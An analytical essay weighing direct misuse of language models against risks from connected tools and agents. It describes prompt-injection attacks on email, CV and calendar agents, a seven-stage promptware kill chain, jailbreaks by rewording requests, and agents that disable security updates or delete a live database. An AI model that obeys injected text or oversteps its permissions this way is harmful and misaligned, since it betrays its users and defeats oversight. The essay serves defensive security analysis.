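# Direct misuse of language models or the tools and agents around them: which is the larger risk?

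## The two kinds of risk and what "largest" can mean

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on language models, and they increasingly connect those chatbots to email accounts, company files and other software. Some security researchers worry mainly about people who use a model to commit a crime, for example by writing fraudulent emails or malware (software that damages or breaks into computers). Others worry mainly about the connections, through which a model can do harm that its user never wanted. Which risk is larger depends a good deal on how one separates the two and what one means by "larger".

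### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model can only output text, so it cannot send an email on its own. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools with descriptions. Tools are programs that the model can call to read data or do something. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests tools that look up the weather, fetch a customer's account details or refund a lost order. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model outputs a short structured request that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the input. The developer's software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole conversation again and answers the user.

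"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Ordinary software runs the tools the model calls, on either the developer's machines or the model company's. So every harmful action a model takes with tools passes through software where someone could, in principle, have added a check.

The model may respond to a result with another request, and the software can repeat this exchange for as long as the task takes. This repetition makes the system an agent, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent fixing a bug might read a file, change it, run a test, read the error message and try again, without anyone approving each step.

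Developers once had to build each connection between a model and an outside service separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives them a common way to do it. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* uses the example of a calendar. A small program called an MCP server offers the chatbot tools such as "retrieve events" and "create event". The user first connects the calendar account, which usually opens all of it to the connector, and then permits the chatbot to use particular tools. Privacy International expects many people to grant that permission permanently, out of the same weariness that makes them click through cookie banners. They have then given the agent delegated authority, meaning the accounts, permissions and credentials that it may use on their behalf. MCP keeps the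 password itself away from the model, but the model can still misuse the account without it.

### Direct misuse and ecosystem risk

Direct misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) lists phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving up money or passwords), malicious code and disinformation as examples. It describes an experiment in which Saha Roy and colleagues got several chatbots, including GPT-4, to write working phishing emails and copy the websites of well-known brands, often without elaborate tricks to get around the models' safety training. None of this needs an agent, because a fraudster can copy the text out of the chat window and send it by hand.

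Ecosystem risk is harm that arises through the tools, connectors, shared components and agents around a model when the person using it means no harm. Its three kinds differ in where the harm starts.

An outsider can hijack the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker places text in an email, web page or document, and a model that reads it treats it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so because the recruiter's instructions and the CV reach it as one stream of text. In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, the attacker inserts commands into a query. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack because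 a database can keep commands and data apart. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The damage depends on the agent's delegated authority. At worst, the attacker can do whatever direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

A component can also be malicious from the start, or an attacker can compromise it later. Agents often rely on connectors, plug-ins and code packages from many makers. Six cyber agencies from five countries describe a hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they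 show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do.

Finally, an agent can do damage without any attacker, which is a no-adversary failure. The same agencies imagine an agent whose task is to keep a system running as much as possible. It switches off security updates because they require a restart, which meets its target but leaves the system open to attack.

US officials divide the field in nearly the same way. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, separates models that encounter adversarial data, models that are insecure (for instance, because their training data was poisoned), and models that harm security without any adversarial input. The second category is narrower than "a bad component", which would also include connectors, and a bad connector can do as much damage as a bad model.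 *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a volunteer software-security project, uses ten categories, including "goal hijack", "supply chain vulnerabilities" and "rogue agents". "Rogue" is a loaded word because it suggests intent, but an agent can destroy data through a plain mistake, and we can count the loss without settling why the agent caused it.

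### Four cases, one of which fits twice

Three questions do most of the sorting: who intended harm, whose authority was in play, and what failed.

| Case | Who intended harm | Whose authority | What failed | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a chatbot write a phishing email | The fraudster, who is the user | The fraudster's own | The model's safeguards against harmful requests | Direct misuse |
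| An email makes an office assistant leak data | The sender, an outsider | The employee's | The separation of instructions from data | Ecosystem risk: hijacked agent |
| A coding agent deletes a database | Nobody | The developer's | Limits on what the agent could do to live data | Ecosystem risk: no-adversary failure |
| A spy group directs a coding agent against its targets | The spy group, which is the user | The group's own, plus access taken from the targets | The model's safeguards, and limits on the agent's use of tools | Both |

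The last row describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The user's intent makes it direct misuse, like the phishing email, but the harm came through the tools and the loop. Without them, the model could have given the spies only advice and code, and they would have had to carry out the break-ins themselves. A strict reading of the definition of ecosystem risk excludes the case because the user was not innocent. That reading keeps the categories distinct, but it obscures the role of the tools and the loop, which a defender would look at first when deciding what to fix.

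The two categories overlap because one is defined by motive and the other mostly by mechanism. Li and Fung separate prompt injection from malicious misuse, but under both they discuss the same experimental worm, which spreads by prompt injection from one email assistant to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also delete the firewall's logs. The user means harm, as in direct misuse, but the authority being abused belongs to the organisation, as in a hijacking. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) separate misuse from malfunction but say that a risk may fall into more than one of their categories.

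### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

Security researchers publish many attacks that never hurt anyone, because part of their job is to find flaws before criminals do. These attacks should not be counted as losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, therefore separates realised harm, which a real person or organisation suffered, from demonstrated capability, which is proof that an attack or failure is possible, with no real victim.

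The two middle rows of the table fall on opposite sides of this line. The office assistant's leak is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. No customer is known to have lost data through it. The deleted database was a live one on the coding platform Replit, and its owner reportedly lost data. News coverage could easily call both "incidents".

The registry's totals show how much the distinction matters. Of its 487 records, 285 became public because researchers staged a demonstration or reported a flaw, and only 5 of those involved a real consequence. The other 202 are attacks seen in the world at large or failures without an adversary, and 179 of those involved a real consequence. Someone who counted records without looking at this field would mostly be counting security researchers' work.

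Whether an act counts as realised harm depends on more than who carried it out. Kumar and colleagues count one research demonstration as realised harm because the researchers' code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to it. A criminal's failed attempt does not count. The same distinction should apply to direct misuse. Saha Roy's phishing emails demonstrated a capability, but a pensioner losing savings to such an email would be a realised harm.

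### Four meanings of "largest"

A little arithmetic helps here. The total harm over some period is roughly

H = N × p × s

where N is the exposure (the number of users, systems or runs in which the harm could have occurred), p is the share of them in which it did occur, and s is the average damage each time. People who call a risk "the largest" may have different parts of this in mind.

"Largest" may mean the most harm done so far, which is H for the past. Comparing that harm requires a common unit. The harm from stolen private messages or a faked intimate picture is hard to express in money, the obvious unit. Counting incidents is no substitute, because incidents differ in scale. Kumar and colleagues, for example, give a malware campaign one record whether it reached one victim or thousands.

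They may mean the most frequent harm for a given exposure, which is p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of event happens 50 times in 10 million uses and another happens 5 times in 10,000. If each event does the same harm, the first kind has done ten times as much harm in total, but the second is a hundred times as likely on any single use. A company deciding whether to switch on an agent needs to know the likelihood per use, which hardly anyone can supply. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search company Perplexity has agents with millions of users, but calculating a rate also requires a count of harmful events among those users. The incident registry lists events without any measure of exposure. The matching unit of exposure for direct misuse is also unclear. It could be requests to a chatbot, criminals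 with access to one, or people who might receive the phishing email, and each choice gives a different rate.

A third meaning is the worst plausible outcome, or how large s could become in a bad case. Past losses are a poor guide to this, so estimates rely more on demonstrations, laboratory tests and modelling. On the misuse side, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. On the side of tools and agents, the six cyber agencies point to agents already used in critical infrastructure and defence, where an error in one component can spread to the rest. Careful people who agree on every past incident can still disagree about which risk is larger in this sense, because they may judge different outcomes to be plausible.

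The last meaning is the most harm added beyond what would have happened without the model. If H₀ is the harm that the same people would have done or suffered anyway, the added harm is H − H₀. A fraudster who has a model write a phishing email might otherwise have written it alone or copied an old one. Direct misuse should therefore be judged by uplift, or how much more the attacker can do with the model than with the means already available. Ecosystem risk needs the same subtraction. An attacker who couldn't use prompt injection might have tricked an employee instead, and human administrators also delete live databases. The subtraction is easier to forget here because prompt injection cannot exist without a model, which makes all of its harm look new. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry has no comparison systems from which to estimate such effects.

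The claims that misuse has done the most harm and that agents are riskier per use may therefore both be true.

### Whether deepfakes count

All four comparisons also depend on which models they include. Deepfakes, fake but realistic recordings or pictures of real people, appear on most lists of AI misuse and account for some of the best-documented losses. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a faked relative. They also cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. But many deepfakes come from image, video and voice models rather than language models, and Bengio and colleagues list image and video generators separately from language systems. These categories are getting harder to separate,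 since some products now handle text, pictures and sound together, and a criminal may use a language model for the script and a voice model for the call.

Including deepfakes widens the question from language models to generative AI as a whole. It adds cases such as phone calls with cloned voices to the total for direct misuse, but nothing comparable to the total for agents. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes from their registry, so comparing its records with a general figure for "AI fraud" means comparing the agents around language models with the misuse of every kind of generative model.

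## The case that direct misuse is the larger risk

People who put direct misuse first start from motive. Somebody who wants to defraud, humiliate or attack other people will keep looking for a way to do it, and a capable model makes more ways affordable. The argument has five premises:

1. People who misuse models intend harm, and they adapt when someone blocks them.
2. One person can reach many victims at little cost.
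3. The victims need not use AI at all.
4. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, which is a model that its developer has published for anyone to download and run.
5. The worst outcomes require someone who wants them.

If all five hold, misuse threatens more people than hijacked or faulty agents do and is harder to stop. Much of the evidence comes from Bengio and colleagues, who do not draw that conclusion. They discuss malicious use alongside malfunctions and broader effects such as job losses, and warn that including a risk in their review does not mean they judge it likely or severe.

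### How well the premises hold up

People who misuse language models adapt to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. People who want a fake sexual image of someone can switch tools when one refuses. AI companies plan for this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of its model GPT-6 Astra, the company tests the model against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked in earlier rounds, and runs new rounds of automated attacks.

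People who directly misuse a model intend harm and adapt when a safeguard blocks them, whereas a coding agent that deletes a database by mistake has no reason to look for another way to do so once its developer removes the permission. But this difference applies only to failures without an attacker. People who hijack agents through prompt injection also intend harm and adapt, so intent and adaptation do not distinguish direct misuse from attacks on agents.

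There is better evidence that AI makes misuse cheap and accessible to people with little technical skill. Bengio and colleagues found that many tools for making fake content cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and allow anonymous use. Underground markets sell packaged AI hacking tools and AI-written ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to buyers who might struggle to write their own.

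Direct misuse can harm people who don't use AI, which widens exposure, the N in the earlier formula. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the UN General Assembly, reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI each week. Most of the world's population is outside that group, but anyone with a phone can receive a call in a cloned voice, and anyone who has been photographed can appear in a fake image. An agent can do damage only after somebody installs it and gives it access, though the damage may fall on someone else, such as a customer whose records a company's agent leaks. Misuse therefore has the wider exposure, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of AI users with everyone else would suggest.

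Open-weight models matter because their developers can do nothing about the copies that attackers run or retrain, while a company that runs its own model keeps some control over it. Security researchers have found experimental malware that, while running, contacts an AI service to generate code that antivirus software will miss. The provider can disrupt such malware by suspending the attacker's account. Packing a model into the malware itself would avoid this, but Bengio and colleagues judged current models too large. However, an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a separate computer can work entirely offline, where no company sees the requests, and can remove the safeguards more easily. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that offenders can train open models further on images of child sexual abuse.

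The remaining premise, that the worst outcomes require intent, is the most doubtful of the five. Most of the evidence for it comes from AI companies' safety frameworks, which concern far larger harms than any criminals have yet caused with a model.

### Fraud, impersonation and cyberattacks

Besides faking calls from executives and relatives, criminals have used AI-made voices and videos to authorise bank transfers in a victim's voice and to trick technical administrators into sharing login details. Others have used fake content for blackmail or to ruin someone's reputation. People are poor at spotting AI-generated content. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers in 80% of cases. Fakes that combine video,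 sound and text seem easier to catch.

Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that these crimes happen, but they know of little systematic data on how often they happen or how much damage they do. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases. In the OECD's database, the number of reported events involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021. Closer attention from journalists could explain part of that rise. But the database also misses cases because victims and companies often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and nobody knows which error is larger.

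For attacks on computer systems and accounts, the review separates the trend from AI's part in it. Bengio and colleagues looked at several kinds of threat between 2024 and 2025 and asked whether AI had contributed to each trend:

| Threat | Trend | AI's contribution, as Bengio and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely |
| Covert influence campaigns | High throughout | Likely |
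| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of new attacks | Rising | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |

The judgement is firmest for phishing and deepfakes, which depend on deceiving a person. Several sources had described many different groups using AI for such deception in real operations, and models can do this work easily. According to the review, some attackers would probably not have tried to steal data and passwords without AI.

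There is strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. State-linked groups have used models to analyse published software flaws, work out how to avoid detection and write code for hacking tools. So far, AI has mostly made existing attack methods faster or larger in scale. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether cyberattacks have become more frequent or more severe as a result. Better detection would also raise the number of known attacks. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

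The evidence in that review stops in December 2025, when the closest thing to a fully automated attack was the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose findings came out in July 2026. UN News (2026) lists cyberattacks, fraud and scams among the dangers that the panel considers already present. The central warning on the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel expects that advanced models may let novices commit fraud, break into computers or misuse biotechnology. It is just as worried about agents, and says there is no scientific guarantee that they will follow their instructions. Its findings strengthen the evidence that misuse is serious, but the panel does not rank misuse first.

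### Sexualised deepfakes

A sexualised deepfake is a fake sexual picture or video of a real person. People often make them with "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Often no money changes hands, so a comparison in dollars would count most of these cases as zero. The harm includes humiliation, bullying and abuse by a partner. Bengio and colleagues also describe people who use such images for blackmail or to drive someone out of politics, journalism or entertainment.

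Several figures give an idea of the scale, though they measure different things. In the ten-country survey mentioned earlier, 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 350 people, reported such images of themselves. A survey can reach victims who never went to the police, but it misses those who don't know that the images exist. Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, but that percentage doesn't measure how many videos or victims there are. In the UK, 15% of adults report having seen pornographic deepfakes, which measures the audience.

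The largest figure comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel puts the combined population of those countries at under a billion, so more than one in every thousand people there is a child this has happened to, and the share among children must be higher. The panel also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. This number is much smaller because it covers only material that the charity's analysts examined, and it counts files rather than children.

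Women and girls make up most of the victims. The vast majority of nudify apps explicitly target women, and schools have reported pupils using them on classmates, mostly girls. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how common this is among schoolchildren. One study they mention interviewed 17 American educators, enough to show concern but too few to estimate a rate.

Recognising a fake voice on the phone can stop a fraud, but recognising a fake sexual image does less good, because classmates can pass a girl's picture around even when they know it is fake. Warning labels also often fail to help people recognise fakes. In one experiment, they raised the share of AI-generated videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%. Prevention seems more promising, and Bengio and colleagues describe removing sexual content from training data as an increasingly effective barrier. Developers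 have not always done this. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train image models such as Stable Diffusion.

In early 2026 the problem reached Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which can also make images. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* (Moon, 2026) mentions an investigation that California began in January. The investigation doesn't establish fault or show how many people were harmed. The episode matters here mainly because Grok combines a language model with an image generator, which weakens the case for leaving deepfakes out of a comparison about language models. It also differs from the misuse of an open-weight model because xAI can change what its service produces.

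Sexualised deepfakes are probably the strongest evidence that misuse is the larger risk if harm is counted in people rather than dollars. Even if the estimate for the 11 countries were ten times too high, the deepfakes would still have affected 120,000 children. Showing that this exceeds the harm from agents would require a similar survey of people harmed by agents.

### How companies set thresholds for dangerous capability

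Bengio and colleagues counted twelve AI companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe what companies will do as their models become more capable, and most such commitments are voluntary. Companies usually name an ability that could lead to a disaster, test each new model for it, and require stronger safeguards once a model has it.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the disasters are very large. "Severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability that could lead there: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the model itself). To get on this list, an ability must meet five criteria:

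- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- The harm would reach the severity just described.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)
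describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-defended targets without a human directing every stage. Both levels require safeguards before release, but Critical models also need them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified what those safeguards must be.

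In June 2025, OpenAI used the framework to prepare for models that approached the High level in biology. On September 1, 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections. It trained the model to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and tightened internal security around the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security.

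A framework of this kind tends to put misuse first because a developer can assess it better before release. OpenAI can test whether a model can find security flaws, and it can safely assume that some of its many users will be malicious. But the damage from a hijacked agent depends largely on the permissions each customer grants later, which OpenAI cannot test in advance. The definition of severe harm also excludes most of the damage such an agent could do, because a deleted company database or a leaked inbox comes nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

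The same definition excludes almost everything criminals have done with AI so far. A fraud that costs a company millions is far too small to count, and so is any single sexualised deepfake. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms. The framework therefore supports the claim that misuse could have the worst outcome, but not that it does the most harm now.

The framework also doesn't fully support the premise that the worst outcomes require intent. The premise is plausible for biological weapons, because someone must normally decide to make and release one. But OpenAI fears that AI self-improvement could accelerate research until people lose control of the AI system, which could happen without a malicious user. In April 2025 the company was studying whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack without human direction, but it did not consider its account of that danger mature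 enough for the main list. By September 2026 it was protecting against harmful hacking by Astra "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means the model itself acts against its developer's or user's intentions. It now monitors for such behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. A more defensible premise is that the catastrophes developers can describe in most detail usually begin with a person who wants to cause them.

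### Whether old crimes count

The main objection is that most of these crimes predate language models and do not need them. Fraudsters wrote persuasive letters long before chatbots, and hackers already had ransomware. On this view, language models add little harm, even if they appear often in police files.

The reply is that an old crime can become cheaper, larger in scale or possible for new kinds of attacker. OpenAI's "net new" test likewise counts an outcome as new if that kind of attacker could not previously have achieved it, or if nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost.

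An example with invented numbers shows why cost matters. Suppose a fraudster needs an hour to research one person and write a convincing message, and values that hour at $20. One target in 200 pays, and the average payment is $1,000. Each attempt brings in $5 on average and costs $20, so the fraudster doesn't bother. If a model reduces the cost to 50 cents, each attempt makes an average profit of $4.50. The fraudster can now profit from targeting people who weren't worth the effort before, even though the messages are no more persuasive.

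The saving matters only if writing the message was the main expense. If finding a working address, getting past the spam filter and moving the stolen money cost another $6 per target, the fraudster would lose $1.50 on each attempt even with the model. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about manipulative content, which often costs more to distribute than to produce. They also report that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

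The reply is most convincing for sexualised deepfakes. A pupil who wanted a realistic naked picture of a classmate once had to be skilled with image software or pay someone who was. An app can now make one from an ordinary photograph. This takes less skill and money, so more people can do it, including children. This answers the part of the objection about older means, but not the part about language models, because the app may not contain one.

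The reply is weaker for hacking. Where AI has helped attackers develop new methods, Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether it has enabled substantial attacks that the attackers lacked the skill to carry out themselves. An experienced criminal who saves time with AI may use that time for another attack, or may stop work earlier.

### The meaning of "largest" that fits best

The case is strongest if risk is judged by harm done so far. Fraud and sexualised deepfakes already have victims, many of whom never chose to use AI, and the survey figures for intimate images suggest that the number of victims is very large. This argument depends on counting image, video and voice models. Without them, the evidence of past harm comes mainly from written fraud and cyberattacks, where AI's share of the damage is much less certain.

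There is also a good case that the worst plausible outcome would come from misuse, especially through biological weapons. This case is weaker than the one about past harm because it relies on tests and forecasts, and some of those forecasts also include disasters that no user intended.

The evidence that direct misuse causes harm that would not have happened otherwise is good for intimate images and mixed for nearly everything else. The case is weakest on how often misuse occurs relative to total use. More than a billion people use chatbots each week, so even a very large number of crimes could be a tiny share of all use.

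## The case that connected tools and agents are the larger risk

Most of the billion people who use chatbots each week don't want to hurt anyone. People who worry more about agents than about criminals think the danger arises when these honest users connect chatbots to other systems. Connecting a chatbot to an inbox or a company's files gives attackers a reason to take it over, and the user can lose the contents without doing anything wrong.

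Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has since collected dozens of cases in which researchers found that a commercial AI product could leak its users' data. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Academic surveys make milder claims. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) says that plain chatbots share many of the same risks, but rates their severity and potential to cascade as "substantially greater" once an agent can act in the world.

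These warnings about agents mostly do not compare the risk with that of fraud or deepfakes. To conclude from them that agents are the larger risk, one must also believe that hijacked agents will be common and will do serious damage.

### How harm passes through an agent

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a simple attack. A stranger sends a user an email that contains hidden instructions. The user's email agent reads it, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the stranger. The attack works only because the agent has four properties.

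An agent reads material that outsiders have written. A programmer fixes the steps of ordinary software in advance, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's steps emerge while the model works through its context, which is all the text in front of it at that moment. The context can include documents, tool results and messages from other agents. An outsider who gets text into it can therefore influence what the agent does next, as well as what it writes.

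The model also cannot reliably separate that material from its instructions. Developers may wrap a retrieved document in a note saying that it is for information only, but the note is just more text, and according to *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) nothing guarantees that it will work. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe risks throughout an agent's loop, starting with what it observes. In a passage that Willison quotes, they reject several proposed fixes, because an attacker can copy the marks a developer puts around outside text or claim the higher rank a developer gives to some instructions.

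Connected agents also add risk because they act with delegated authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) contrasts a chatbot without tools, where a successful manipulation produces objectionable text, with a connected agent, where it can produce a command to read, write, send or run something. The agent's authority is often too broad. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns about permissions that exceed the task or last too long. An agent may also check a permission at the first step of a task and still rely on it at the fifth, when it may be out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the software that runs agents rarely checks again.

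Finally, the agent acts, and the harm it can do depends on its permissions. The Frontier Model Forum expects the same injection to do little in an agent with narrow permissions, but to leak data or change systems in one that can reach many files and stored passwords. In the earlier formula, H = N × p × s, the model's susceptibility mostly determines p and the permissions mostly determine s. Permissions also limit the damage when there is no attacker and the agent misunderstands a harmless request.

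### The confused deputy

Security researchers named this problem long before chatbots existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

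Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file where it would write debugging information. One user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, destroying the billing information.

Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart. His remedy was the "capability", a kind of key that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would use its own key for the statistics and the user's key for the debugging information. A user without a key to the billing file could not then have directed the compiler to it.

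An email agent is in much the same position, because it acts with the user's authority while reading text written by strangers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agents. They want systems to track who authorised each action and which untrusted material influenced it.

David C doubts that Hardy's kind of remedy is available for language models. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers these models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make confusion less likely and less damaging. He likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger may do. That would stop it from forwarding the user's messages, but also from checking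 the user's calendar to answer an invitation.

The software around a confusable model can still keep the two authorities apart. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules when the program runs. This seems to me the best technical answer to David C's pessimism, but it works only if the developer built the whole system that way. Willison thinks that designs for developers don't help users who combine tools themselves.

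### The lethal trifecta

Willison has a simpler test for users. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted content that can carry instructions, have access to private data worth stealing, and be able to send that data out. The rule is attractive because removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft even if the model is as easy to fool as before, so developers don't have to wait for a model that resists every injection.

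In the email example, the user could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive messages, or let it write only to approved addresses. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. Willison usually prefers to restrict outside communication because that reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Willison welcomed it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against someone determined to steal their data.

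Restricting communication is hard because even loading a picture from a website can pass information to whoever runs the site. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, despite a rule limiting which web addresses it could open. Anthropic has fixed this flaw. The trifecta also concerns only theft, but an agent that cannot contact the outside world can still delete files. OpenAI warns that an injection can make ChatGPT's answers less accurate even in Lockdown Mode.

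People can easily assemble the trifecta by accident. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone but can leak the files when combined. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers. A chatbot company can fix its own product, and Willison says that most have done so promptly, but it cannot protect a combination of tools that a user puts together later.

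*Agentic AI and Security* suggests splitting the work so that no session has all three parts. One session examines a company's code and lists what needs to be looked up. A second searches the web without access to the code, and a third uses the results. A person reads the notes passed between sessions, because the web session could pass on an injection along with its findings.

### Promptware

Schneier and three co-authors think that the term "prompt injection" makes the problem sound too small. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

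1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model past its safety training.
3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals what data and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions lodge in the agent's memory, or in documents that it will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs, devices or people.
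7. Action on objective: the agent steals data, moves money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

An attack can skip stages. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter essay by the same four researchers, describes a demonstration that began with instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The attack did not use reconnaissance or command and control.

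Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents. None of the 3 cases from 2023 completed four or more stages of an attack, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. No attack completed more than five. The researchers picked prominent cases, and most are demonstrations, so the trend is a poor guide to how many people suffer such attacks. But it suggests that newer products give attackers more capabilities to exploit. For example, an attack has little chance of persisting in an assistant without a memory.

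Memory also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. Schneier and Raghavan observe that an agent's summary of a poisoned conversation includes the injection, while wiping the conversation also deletes the useful context. They advise assuming that the first stage of an attack will succeed and blocking the later ones, for instance by restricting what the agent may do. This demands more of a company than installing a filter for suspicious text, and the company has to accept a less capable agent.

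### Why one attack could reach many people

Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned web page or document can compromise every user whose software retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 agents read a page and one in 1,000 follows the instructions planted in it. The attacker then has 100 victims from one page, while a fraudster who telephones people with a cloned voice has to persuade each of them separately. The contrast with mass phishing is weaker, because sending another email also takes almost no extra effort.

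Misuse can reach more people, but agents may offer more occasions for attack, because a busy agent can open hundreds of emails and web pages in a day and any of them could contain an injection. However, the figure of a billion covers everyone who uses conversational AI, and many of them may never have connected it to anything sensitive.

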